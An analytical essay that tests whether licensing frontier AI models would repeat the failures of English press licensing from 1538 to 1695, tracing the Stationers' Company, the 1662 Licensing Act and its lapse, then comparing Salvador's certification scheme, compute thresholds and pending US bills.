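# Would Licensing Frontier AI Models Repeat the Failures of Early Modern Press Licensing?

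## The comparison and what it would have to show

From 1538 until 1695, with interruptions, anyone who wanted to print a book in England was supposed to get official permission first. A London trade guild, the Stationers' Company, helped the state enforce the rule and profited from it. Historians remember the system for censorship, monopoly and the many forbidden books that appeared anyway.

Since 2023 researchers and AI companies have proposed a comparable rule for the most powerful AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Tom Wheeler discusses in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested licensing the deployment of such models and perhaps their development too. Howard (2023) attacked that proposal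 at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Opponents of these schemes can cite English press licensing as a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends on why the English system went wrong and how much of it a licence for models would copy.

### Permission first, or punishment afterwards

A licence is official permission that someone must obtain before acting, in this case before printing a book or training or releasing an AI model. The law usually lets people act and holds them responsible for any harm afterwards, but a licensing requirement makes the act unlawful until an authority approves it. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) describes a version for AI in which the government would presume a service unlawful before it existed if the provider could not show enough fairness and accuracy. New medicines also need approval before they can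 be sold. The general name for this is approval regulation, under which nobody may make or sell a product until a regulator accepts evidence of its safety.

Lawyers call a bar imposed before publication a prior restraint. In early modern England, an official called the licenser read the manuscript and, if he approved it, gave his imprimatur, a written permission that printers often reproduced in the book. Punishment after publication included prosecution for seditious libel, the crime of publishing words that bring government into contempt. The difference mattered to contemporaries such as John Milton, whose *Areopagitica* (1644) is the best-known attack on the English system. As Dobranski points out in *Principle and Politics*, Milton objected to the licensing order, not to all censorship.

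The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* required a book to be entered in the Stationers' Company's register as well as licensed by the state. A Company member who entered a title gained the sole right to print it, which was a property right among tradesmen. The Crown could also grant a printing patent, a sole right to print one book or a whole class of them, such as Bibles or law books.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that American frontier laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models running on their own servers. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for users to run themselves. A licence could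 be required for training a model, releasing it, or publishing its weights. Licensing can also be de facto, when firms in practice wait for the government's consent without any licensing law.

### English press control in outline

The copyright historian Ronan Deazley has written commentaries on the main English documents, and the dates below mostly follow them. His *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538* (2008) treats Henry VIII's proclamation as the precedent for licensing before publication. Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law* adds that the proclamation required all books to go to the Privy Council or its deputies for examination.

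| Date | Event | Effect on printing |
|---|---|---|
| 1538 | Henry VIII issues a proclamation against unlicensed books | Books need approval before printing |
| 1557 | Mary I charters the Stationers' Company | Only its members and holders of royal patents may print |
| 1559 | Elizabeth I issues her Injunctions | A church commission becomes responsible for licensing |
| 1586 | Star Chamber, a royal court, issues a decree on printing | The Company gains powers of search and seizure; each member may keep only a set number of apprentices |
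| 1637 | Star Chamber issues a stricter decree | Different officials license different subjects; register entry becomes compulsory |
| July 1641 | Parliament abolishes Star Chamber | The controls collapse |
| June 1643 | Parliament passes its own ordinance | Licensing returns, under Parliament instead of the Crown |
| 1662 | Parliament passes the Licensing Act | The 1637 system returns in statutory form |
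| 1679 | The Act lapses | England has no licensing statute for six years |
| 1685 | Parliament revives the Act | Licensing resumes |
| 1695 | The Commons refuses to renew the Act | Licensing before publication ends |

### The argument, premise by premise

People who invoke this history against AI licensing seldom set the argument out in full. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Press licensing in England produced censorship, served established firms and failed to stop the books it was meant to stop.
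2. Features of licensing itself caused these results, and not the accidents of Tudor and Stuart government.
3. A licence for frontier models would share those features.
4. So a licence for frontier models would fail in the same ways.

The historical premise contains three charges, and the evidence for them is uneven. Regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates, is the best supported. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, cites Joseph Loewenstein's judgement that everything new in that decree, with two exceptions, served the monopolies of the London stationers. There is also contemporary evidence that enforcement failed. Mary I chartered the Stationers' Company in 1557 and a year later issued a proclamation against heretical books from foreign and secret presses. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, quotes a Commons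 committee's complaint in 1695 that the Act had "in no wise answered the end" Parliament had in view. The committee was arguing against renewal, so it had a motive to say this. An estimate of how many seditious books licensing deterred, compared with how many got through, would be better evidence.

*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) reports that of about 1,600 titles in the Stationers' Company's register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty carry a record of an official licence. It also cites the historian Cyndia Clegg, who found church authorisation for 3 per cent of entries in the 1560s, 7 per cent in the 1570s and 42 per cent in the 1580s. For 1603 to 1625, she estimates that the authorities tried to suppress, or to punish the makers of, fewer than one in a hundred books. These figures are evidence against the view that licensers read everything from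 1557 onwards. But a low rate of suppression could also mean that authors and printers had learned what not to submit. The charge that licensing suppressed writing would be stronger if there were evidence of manuscripts that licensers cut or rejected, or that writers withheld, and weaker if there were evidence that licensers approved most books with little scrutiny.

The comparison depends mostly on the premise that licensing caused the damage, which is also the premise critics most often take for granted. If it is true, the damage should come and go with licensing, and the collapse of controls in England in 1641 provides a rough test. Drawing on the press historian Fredrick Siebert, Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*, reports that journeymen then opened their own shops, piracy spread and register entries dwindled. In April 1643 the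 Company petitioned Parliament both for "severe Examiners" to license books and for protection of its property in copies. Parliament restored licensing in June. This is good evidence that the Company's profits depended on the state's controls, and that the Company knew it.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Under Elizabeth, Parliament passed eleven statutes on treason and sedition and the queen issued eleven proclamations against particular works. Clegg traces most of the reign's censorship to the proclamations, so much of it happened outside the licensing system. The gap after 1679 is not a clean test, because in May 1680 Charles II issued a proclamation suppressing all newsbooks that lacked official approval. The monopoly also had separate origins in the charter and royal patents. A state could in principle require licences without giving a guild the sole right to print and a share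 in the policing. If that combination did the harm, the history is a warning against the combination, and its implications for licensing in general are much less clear.

Anyone can test the claim about shared features against the text of a particular scheme. The 1637 decree told licensers to refuse books against the Church of England's doctrine, against the government, or against "good life, or good manners", which left much to each licenser's temperament. A model licence would support the claim if its standard were that loose, leading laboratories helped write and apply it, and others could easily train models in secret. The claim would look weak if the licence depended on measured dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would look weaker still if established firms had no part in enforcement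 and the regulator worked at a chokepoint, a stage of production that few parties control.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs some care. A system could be too weak to stop forbidden books and still strong enough to censor if the burden fell on law-abiding printers while clandestine ones escaped. Evidence on who complied would show whether it did. Whether a licence is worth having also depends on how much harm each release could do and how harmful the power to refuse is, so one that misses some dangerous releases might be justified, and one that stops nearly all of them might not be. The English record can help estimate how often licensing fails, but it offers much less evidence of how much harm a failure would do when the licence covers models instead of pamphlets.

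### Who has compared AI with print, and what they claim

Much of the writing comparing AI with the printing press is not about licensing. In *Information superhighways*, the print historian Pettegree (2025) observes that communication technologies from print to AI go through much the same stages, with fascination and a rush of capital giving way to pessimism when the money proves hard to earn back. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Wheeler recalls a sixteenth-century vicar who told his flock to "root out printing" before it rooted them out, and compares the warning with later alarms about railways and the telegraph. Such parallels give some reason to discount panic, but they can't show whether licensing works, because the same story fits technologies that governments licensed and ones they left alone.

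Wheeler comes closer in Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era*, arguing that governments may be unable to dictate the behaviour of thousands of models and should concentrate on AI's effects, through audits and transparency. His historical example is Pope Leo X, who could not control the scattered presses and in 1515 banned the publication of unapproved books. But a ban on unapproved books is itself a form of licensing, and it applies before a book has had any effect. In a separate essay on licensing AI, Wheeler objects on economic grounds, calling a licence inherently anti-competitive.

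The fullest study with AI in view is by a doctoral candidate at McGill University's law faculty, Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*. He follows English law on printing from the arrival of the press in the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright act of 1710. His method joins legal history to the *longue durée* of the French historian Fernand Braudel, which looks for slow structural forces behind events. Four patterns come out of it:

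- Regulators supported the press at first and constrained it once it threatened their interests.
- Rules came out of dealings between interest groups, and the balance depended on whether those groups pursued separate aims or joined forces.
- Once the state and the Stationers had formed an alliance, only disruption from outside could correct it.
- Economic power decided who shaped the rules.

Cinar concludes that influence over regulation took both money and a direct stake in the technology, and that a wider range of interest groups was needed to check monopoly and censorship. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI regulation* (2025), he extends this to the present, saying that "today's tech giants influence how AI is governed".

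This supports the charge of capture and suggests a mechanism that could carry over to AI, but it gives less support to the rest of the argument. Cinar relies mainly on secondary sources and does not examine how consistently the authorities applied their laws, so the study does not help establish that enforcement failed. It covers charters, patents and copyright together with licensing and does not try to isolate the effect of licensing. Cinar also says that AI's scale, speed and complexity have no direct historical parallel, and he offers the case as a way to notice patterns, not as a prescription. He recommends including more groups in decisions about AI, which is compatible with licensing if the licensed firms are not the only participants.

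In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Dickinson (2026) uses English press control, including licensing, as one of his main examples of a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then legislate. He explains that the Crown turned to prior restraint because countless copies of a seditious pamphlet were already circulating by the time officials caught its author. He concludes that general law on fraud, injury and crime can handle AI, and that special statutes tend to entrench incumbents. His English history relies heavily on one general history of free speech, by Jacob Mchangama, and largely assumes that the Star Chamber's demand for a licence for every book was met, although Deazley's counts show a much patchier practice. He also groups licensing with comic-book codes and other controls, which makes it hard to tell what effect the licence had. Supporters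 of AI licensing could use his explanation of the Crown's motive for their own case, because nobody can recall published model weights.

Other critics reach similar conclusions without using the English record. Howard expects a licensing board to concentrate power, invite capture and still fail, because people can steal or copy weights. He argues from the Enlightenment's faith in broad access to knowledge. He also quotes two policy analysts who count the printing press among technologies that policymakers did little to restrict, which is wrong for England. amdatalakehouse's Substack essay *When Gatekeepers Panic* likens calls to license open-weight models to the fight over Diderot's *Encyclopédie* in eighteenth-century France. It compares what the gatekeepers said, which leaves open whether the danger is real this time.

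In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Byrne (2026) responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for frontier companies to slow down together under outside evaluators and, in time, regulation. Byrne argues from history that the state is probably the worst custodian of powerful publication technologies, citing the East German Stasi and recent campaigns over online content. This argument is about governments and information, and it applies to licensing only if a licence makes the government a custodian in the same sense.

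Books and models differ in several obvious ways. Like a book, a model can put opinions and information before a reader, but it can also act, for instance by writing and running code. Presses were cheap enough for people to set them up "in corners", as Parliament complained in 1643, whereas Howard put the cost of training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at around $100 million. Someone who obtains a model's weights can duplicate them for almost nothing, while a pirate printer had to print every copy. A licenser could read a whole manuscript, but an examiner can only sample what a model might produce.

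## How press licensing worked and why it ended

The 1662 Act is the best source on how press licensing worked, because its text sets out nearly every step. Suppose that in 1664 a London bookseller bought a physician's treatise on fevers and wanted to print it.

### From manuscript to bookshop

He first had to find the right licenser. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* assigned licensers by subject. The Lord Chancellor and the senior judges licensed books on the common law, and the Secretaries of State licensed books on history and affairs of state. The Earl Marshal, who had charge of coats of arms, licensed books on heraldry. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed everything else, including divinity, medicine and philosophy, so a bishop, or someone he appointed, would decide whether the book on fevers could be published. The heads of the two universities could license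 books for printing there, but not books on law or government.

The licenser received a complete handwritten copy, including the preface, dedication and tables, and could ask for a second copy if the book was in English. If he approved it, he signed a statement, worded almost like the 1637 decree, that it met the standard for religion, government and manners. The printer had to put this imprimatur at the front of the book with the licenser's name. The licenser kept a manuscript copy in his official records so that he could catch anyone who added a passage after approval. The Act set no fee or deadline for his work.

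The bookseller also had to enter the title in the Stationers' Company's register. Acts of Parliament, proclamations and papers ordered by the king or a Secretary of State were exempt.

He then needed a lawful printer. The Act aimed to reduce the number of master printers to twenty as existing ones died, not counting the king's and the universities' printers. The archbishop and the bishop filled vacancies, and each printer gave a £300 bond to print only licensed books. A master could keep two presses, or three if he had held one of the Company's top offices, so the twenty masters would have had little more than forty presses between them. A master could train one to three apprentices, depending on his rank in the Company.

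Similar controls covered the trades that supplied printers. Only four master founders could legally cast type. A carpenter who built a press, a smith who forged its ironwork or a landlord who knowingly let a cellar to a printer had to tell the Company first or pay £5. In the Act, Parliament also blamed secret printing on unemployed journeymen, trained workmen who had no shop of their own, so it required a master who had no journeyman to hire one who asked for work, even if he didn't need the help. A journeyman who refused a job faced at least three months in prison.

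Foreign books had separate rules. Importers could land them only at London, unless a bishop gave special permission, and had to submit a catalogue to the archbishop or the bishop. Customs officers held the packages until a scholar chosen by the bishops and a member of the Stationers' Company came to open them.

Enforcement relied on searches. The Company's Master and Wardens, or royal messengers with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State, could take a constable and search, at any time, houses and shops where they had probable reason to suspect printing or binding. They could demand to see the licence for anything on the press, seize unlicensed sheets and take the offenders to a magistrate, who had to jail them until trial. They needed a special warrant from the king or a Secretary to search the homes of peers or of people outside the book trades. A convicted printer was barred from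 the trade for three years, and for life after a second offence. Judges could add fines, imprisonment or corporal punishment short of "Life or Limb".

### Two permissions and the bargain behind them

The bookseller now had the state's permission for the book's contents and the Company's permission for ownership of the title. When the Company entered a title in its register, it was not judging whether the book was pious or loyal. The two permissions are easy to confuse, partly because the Company also called its own consent a licence.

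The Company's permission grew out of its 1557 charter. The Company then made ordinances requiring members to get the Wardens' consent to print a work and to enter it in the register. Deazley mentions that the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings in December 1557 for printing without that consent. A member's right to an entered title had no time limit, and the member could sell it or leave it to heirs. Authors who did not belong to the Company could not hold the right.

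The Company's consent gave a printer no protection from the state. John King had the Company's consent to print *A Sack Full of News* shortly before Mary's Privy Council condemned it as a "lewd play". In 1599 the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London ordered the burning of books that the Company had licensed. The counts for Elizabeth's reign show that many titles entered the register with no sign of official approval. Clegg's breakdown of those counts suggests that the stationers thought only certain subjects needed it. In the 1560s, 72 per cent of the books with church authorisation dealt with religion or politics, and most of the rest were in foreign languages or translated from living Continental authors. The bibliographer W. W. Greg estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of London books from 1576 to 1640 were entered in the register at all.

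Historians disagree about what Mary wanted from the charter. Its preamble promises a "suitable remedy" for seditious and heretical books. Harry Ransom took this at face value, as a plan to regulate the press through the guild. John Feather calls the grant "a perfectly regular transaction" for the guild's benefit, which the guild had probably initiated. The stationers had petitioned for a charter as early as 1542. Elizabeth's conduct also supports his view. She confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if she had seen it mainly as a tool of religious censorship.

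Star Chamber later linked the two permissions, the licence and the register entry, more firmly. Deazley traces the formal collaboration between Company and state to a decree of 1566. The decree of 1637, which Rushworth gives in full in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, completed it. A printer who lacked either permission lost his trade for life, and only twenty men, named in the decree, could run a printing house.

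The Crown got enforcers who knew the trade's premises and workmen and had their own reasons to hunt for secret presses, which could pirate a profitable title as easily as print sedition. In return the Company got a legal cap on competition, a ban on importing books to which its members held the rights, and far heavier penalties for piracy than four shillings. Under the 1662 Act a pirate forfeited the books and paid 6s. 8d. for each copy, half to the king and half to the owner who sued promptly.

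People in the trade understood this exchange and tried to use it. Deazley reports that in November 1660 a group of printers who resented the booksellers' power within the Company asked Charles II for a company of their own, which they called "the only means" of preventing seditious and heretical printing. Nothing came of the petition, but it shows how readily printers could present a commercial grievance as an offer to help with censorship.

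### What changed between 1637 and 1662

A first attempt at a new press law failed in 1661, when the Commons refused to exempt peers' houses from searches. In May 1662 the king sent word that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped to cause the civil war, and urged the Commons to pass a bill quickly. It became law nine days later. Much of it copied the 1637 decree, including the limit of twenty printers, the £300 bond and most of the division of books among licensers.

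| | 1637 decree | 1662 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Star Chamber | King and Parliament |
| First offence by a printer | Loss of the trade for life, with further punishment | Loss of the trade for three years, with further punishment |
| Working a press without being an allowed printer | Pillory and a whipping through London | The Act's general penalties |
| Reprints of licensed books | A new licence every time | A new licence only for additions or changes |
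| Who could search | The Company's Master and Wardens, or two master printers whom the archbishop or bishop appointed | The Master and Wardens, or royal messengers |
| Where searchers took offenders | To the archbishop or bishop | To a justice of the peace |
| Duration | No end date | Two years |

The Act kept the decree's limit of four master type-founders and capped the number of their apprentices, contrary to Deazley's claim that it dropped the decree's rules for type-founders.

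The change in who searched reflected a wider shift of power from the guild to the state. In June 1660 the Privy Council had created the office of Surveyor of the Press and given it to John Birkenhead, a former royalist newspaper editor. Roger L'Estrange replaced him in August 1663 and stayed until 1688. L'Estrange's appointment also filled a gap in the Act by giving him authority over all books and printed pictures outside the subjects the Act listed. The 1637 decree had put "Poetry, or whatsoever" under the bishops, but the Act left out poetry and mentioned only sciences and arts, which may be why some books had no obvious licenser.

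L'Estrange had won the post with a pamphlet arguing that the government could not trust the stationers to police what they sold, and he quarrelled with the Company throughout his time in office. His doubts were reasonable, because a bookseller could make money from a seditious pamphlet as well as from a licensed one. The Company did less of the policing as the Surveyor and the royal messengers took over suppression, but the Act still protected its members' titles and patents in full.

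The two-year term had the largest consequences. Opponents would have needed both houses and the king to repeal a permanent law, but either house could end an expiring one by refusing to renew it. Parliament renewed the Act in 1664 and 1665, and revived the lapsed Act for seven years in June 1685.

### The fight over renewal

In early 1693 Parliament revived the Act again, but only for a year and the session after that. Eleven peers protested that the Act left learning to "the arbitrary will and Pleasure of a mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser" (quoted in Robertson 2020, *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*). They also objected that it destroyed authors' property in their work and set up monopolies.

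Pamphleteers had joined in by then. In January 1693 Charles Blount published an updated abridgement of Milton's *Areopagitica*, signed with Milton's initials. He attached an attack on the licenser, Edmund Bohun, who lost his post that month. In a pamphlet addressed to MPs, an anonymous writer put the cost of licensing at £20 to £40 a year for each bookseller or printer, and asked why people could talk, preach and write at their own peril but not print on the same terms.

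The philosopher John Locke took an interest at the same time. His friend Edward Clarke was the MP for Taunton. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008), the two men and the lawyer John Freke formed a small circle, the "College", which tried to get measures through Parliament with Clarke's help. When the 1693 renewal came up, Locke wrote to Clarke and asked him to "have some care of book-buyers" as well as booksellers. He complained that the Company's monopoly on the ancient Latin authors gave scholars poor editions at high prices.

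Locke developed these points in a memorandum, probably written in December 1694. Robertson reports that Locke circulated it among Whig friends in Parliament. In part of it, Locke attacked licensing itself. He saw no reason why a man should not print whatever he was free to speak, and answer for either afterwards if he broke the law. He argued that gagging people in case they talked sedition made as much sense as locking up everyone who might commit treason. But he directed more of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". He wanted exclusive rights to end 50 or 70 years after a book's first printing or its author's death, and he thought it absurd for anyone living to own the works of authors who had died before printing existed.

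In January 1695 a Commons committee on expiring laws recommended keeping the press Act. The House voted on the committee's proposals on 11 February. According to the House of Commons Journal, members agreed to continue three other statutes, on criminal punishment, debtors' fraud and the registration of court judgments, but rejected the proposal to continue the press Act. Deazley notes that nobody called for a count of the votes. On the same day the House appointed a committee, which included Clarke, to draft a new bill for regulating printing.

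Clarke's bill kept licensing only for books on divinity, law, affairs of state and the history of the realm. To compensate, it made people easier to trace by requiring every work to name its printer and place of printing. Anyone named on a work would answer for it along with the author. The bill did not protect titles in the Company's register. Within four days the Master of the Company had called an emergency meeting, and the Company's members told the Commons that they, and many widows who lived off the rights to such titles, would be "utterly ruined".

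On 14 March, Clarke and Freke told Locke who opposed the bill. The Court, the bishops and the Company all complained that it failed to secure property. For the Court, this meant being able to go on granting patents, and for the Company, it meant having its register decide ownership. Clarke and Freke could not tell what the bishops meant, and suspected that they had joined in because property was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The bill was still in committee when the session ended.

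The House of Lords, meanwhile, had put the 1662 Act back into the bill that continued the other expiring laws. According to the chronology in *Continuance of Laws Act 1694*, the amended bill returned to the Commons on 8 April. On 17 April Clarke read out the Commons' reasons for refusing the addition, and the Lords gave way the next day. The 1662 Act expired in May when the session closed.

### The Commons' reasons, one by one

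The House of Commons Journal prints seventeen numbered reasons and a final unnumbered one. The Commons objected that the Act:

1. had failed to stop seditious books, for which it set no penalty of its own, while it heavily punished things that did not concern Church or state;
2. gave patent holders property in books whether or not the Crown had any right to grant it;
3. required entry in the Company's register, so that Parliament could not order its own printing, and the Company could block harmless books or claim other people's work;
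4. confined the import of books to London unless a bishop gave special permission;
5. let the Company or the bishops stop imports even there, by failing to send an inspector;
6. set no time limit for the inspection, so that an importer could go under while his stock lay idle or rotted;
7. forbade customs officers to open a packet of books before the inspectors came, although they couldn't know that it held books until they opened it;
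8. confirmed patents that gave the Company most of the classical authors and kept better foreign editions out;
9. did not fix what a licenser could charge, which had allowed "great Oppression";
10. limited the number of workmen, and so kept trained printers and founders from their trade;
11. made master printers take on journeymen for whom they had no work;
12. stopped people outside the Company from selling books without a bishop's licence, and so forced them to buy their freedom to trade from the Company;
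13. punished binders and sellers for handling pirated copies that they had no means of recognising;
14. punished smiths who forged ironwork for a press without telling the Company, though they might not know what it was for;
15. banned "offensive" books without saying what made a book offensive;
16. exposed every house, a peer's included, to search by day or night if a messenger with a warrant suspected that it held unlicensed books;
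17. let judges impose any punishment they pleased short of death or maiming;
18. exempted one printer, John Streater, from all of its rules, when the Commons saw no cause to treat him differently from anyone else.

Twelve of these eighteen objections (2 to 8 and 10 to 14) concern imports, labour, bookselling or the ownership of titles. Only the complaints about fees and the word "offensive" directly concern how licensers judged manuscripts. The Commons did not argue that it was wrong in principle for an official to read a book before publication.

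Most of the objections on the list are therefore to the trade controls that came with the licence. The objections to an undefined standard, uncapped fees, broad searches and open-ended punishment could apply to a licence without those controls. The Commons complained about delay in the inspection of imports, but that complaint would apply to any examiner without a deadline.

The Act's first clause banned seditious books, and a later clause punished anyone working in or for the printing trades who broke any part of the Act. The opening charge, that the Act set no penalty for seditious books, is therefore overstated. It is more accurate about authors, because the penalty didn't cover them unless they worked in or for those trades.

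### Accident or principle

The Victorian historian Thomas Babington Macaulay observed that in the Commons' reasons for ending licensing, "not a word is said" on the great question of whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. Many historians have followed him. J. P. Kenyon thought the Commons acted because of the Stationers' Company's grip on the trade "rather than any abstract love of freedom", and Deazley agrees that the reasons had little to do with free speech. Alan Downie also agrees, and adds that nobody published a formal defence of press freedom between 1688 and 1695.

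The strongest evidence for this reading comes from February, when the House ordered a new press bill on the same day it dropped the old Act. It would hardly have done so if it had opposed licensing on principle. Clarke's draft also kept licensers for religion, law and politics, where a government had most reason to censor. The draft seems to have failed mainly for commercial reasons, because it left the booksellers' property unprotected.

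Robertson argues that principle counted for much more. He shows that Downie is wrong about the publications. Besides Blount's pamphlet, 1689 saw a complete English translation of Spinoza's defence of free thought and speech, and a tract by Edmund Hickeringill with a section on the restraint of the press. Robertson also cites people who saw the politics firsthand. Bohun wrote in 1693 that his Whig enemies were struggling for "unlicensed printing, or the liberty of the press". In January 1694 an MP, William Cooke, told him that one side of the House was "against any restraint of the press".

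Milton's influence on the Commons can be traced through Blount and Locke. Raymond Astbury traces Locke's memorandum to Blount's pamphlet and the anonymous one of 1693, and Blount's pamphlet to Milton's *Areopagitica*. Geoff Kemp notes that Locke names Blount's pamphlet in a letter. Robertson finds Locke's objections to vague terms, searches of peers' houses and the price of the classics in the Commons' reasons against licensing.

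Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kemp cites a letter that Locke wrote on 1 March 1695, after both the memorandum and the vote, so it doesn't prove that Blount shaped Locke's argument. Bohun had just lost his job to the people he was describing and may have exaggerated their aims. Clarke's role in presenting the reasons makes it plausible that Locke influenced them, but they leave out Locke's comparison between printing and speaking. Their closest remark is that the common law could already punish seditious books.

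Macaulay's evidence also has a weakness, because the Commons wrote their reasons to persuade the Lords, who had just tried to restore the Act and whose members included the bishops. Complaints about monopoly and bad drafting were more likely to persuade them than a defence of free printing, so the lack of an argument from principle is weak evidence of what MPs believed. Robertson also objects to treating prices as a separate matter, since expensive books limit the freedom to read.

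Much of the disagreement comes from treating the end of licensing as a single decision. The Commons deliberately refused to renew the 1662 Act, out of hostility to both the licensers and the Company. But Parliament never voted to end licensing altogether. Licensing ended completely because Clarke's bill ran out of time in a quarrel over property, which can fairly be called an accident. That accident doesn't explain why Parliament rejected almost every further bill to regulate the press over the next ten years.

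## How a licence for frontier models would work

The 1662 Act set out what a bookseller had to do at each step between manuscript and shop. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes the closest equivalent for AI. This early proposal never became law, but it covers a model from the plan to train it through to its use by the public, so it includes most of the choices that anyone designing a licence has to make.

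*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of the US Congress have since put forward. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new text. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

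### Salvador's scheme, step by step

A company would need a Training Authorization before it starts training a model large enough to fall under the scheme. This covers the details of the model, a timetable for training, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow during training, and proof that the company has the agreed safety and security measures in place. Salvador requires this first approval before training partly to protect the weights from theft.

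While the regulator monitors the training run, it draws up the Certification Basis, a list of requirements that the model must meet before anyone can lawfully deploy it. The company plans a set of experiments for each requirement. One requirement might be that the model gives amateurs little help with making a dangerous virus. The company might test that by comparing amateurs who use the model with amateurs who have only a search engine.

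After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

Salvador based the outline of the scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft in the United States. A manufacturer brings a design to the agency, the two agree on prototype tests, and the manufacturer may not sell the aircraft until the agency accepts the evidence. The scheme goes further than press licensing in one respect, because the regulator has to agree before the model exists, while the licenser of 1662 saw a finished manuscript.

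Salvador expects trouble at five points:

- Companies might deploy a model without permission, for instance by using it only inside the company.
- The regulator has to write requirements that are specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready.
- Each requirement needs a reliable experiment to go with it.
- A threshold based on computing power might fail to filter out safe models.
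- The process might burden American developers enough to slow innovation.

The difficulties with requirements and experiments are probably the most serious. An aircraft regulator has published airworthiness regulations and can draw on decades of experience with failed wings and engines. In 2024, nobody had comparable requirements for a general-purpose model. Salvador's urgent recommendations were to improve evaluation techniques, begin specifying when a model is ready for deployment, and better track and detect the use of computing power. The scheme therefore depended on work that researchers and officials had not yet done.

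The timing of the Certification Basis is also a problem. The two sides write it during training, so a company commits itself to the most expensive part of the project before it knows exactly what its model will have to pass. Setting the list earlier would be fairer to the company, but the regulator would have to guess which dangerous capabilities will appear. Salvador notes that some abilities have emerged in sudden jumps that developers did not predict, although researchers dispute how real those jumps are.

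### What brings a model under the rules

Salvador's trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act also uses a compute threshold, starting at 10²⁶ operations, and then adds tiers based on a developer's revenue and spending.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights in the model, multiplied by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, which is just over 10²⁶. The main attraction of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when a regulator can't yet test the model's capabilities.

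Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one each year. Salvador reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and that algorithms have improved at a similar pace. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, well under the threshold. Over the same period, many unremarkable models would come to exceed the threshold as developers used more compute. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch dangerous models that use less compute, but this would also catch more harmless ones.

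Capability tests would measure the danger directly. They suit decisions about release, which is where Salvador's scheme uses them, but they work badly for deciding who needs a licence before training, because there is no model to test yet. Firm size is easy to check, and using it spares universities and start-ups, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A small developer with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model and stay exempt, so the tiers in the July bill make more sense as a way to divide the burden than as a measure of risk.

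Each of these triggers is narrower than that of the 1662 Act, which covered nearly everything anyone might print, including the treatise on fevers. As a result, most of the licensers' work concerned books that threatened nobody. A threshold set at the frontier would exempt almost all software, and Salvador considers the small number of frontier models one of the main reasons to think approval could work.

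### Who does the testing

In Salvador's scheme, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them, much as drug companies run clinical trials overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The SAFE AI draft would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that do the checking in place of the government.

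The July version of FRONTIER shows how the private route could work. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes two checks. Every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor, who certifies that the company follows its own published safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation also assesses whether the framework would be adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. The second check matters because a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

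The Foundation likes this arrangement because private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government and compete with each other. The Institute for Security and Technology is more doubtful. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it comments on a policy blueprint that also assumes private assessors, and points out that someone would have to build that industry from scratch. It argues that with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, government testing could be both faster and more independent.

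The Institute has the better argument on numbers. A market of assessors is an elaborate system for only five customers, and losing one could seriously hurt an assessor's business. Competition could also reward leniency if developers choose their own assessors, so it matters who appoints and pays them. The Foundation's point about expertise is harder to answer. The Institute itself warns that a gate binds only as far as the federal testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the capacity to run it. CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

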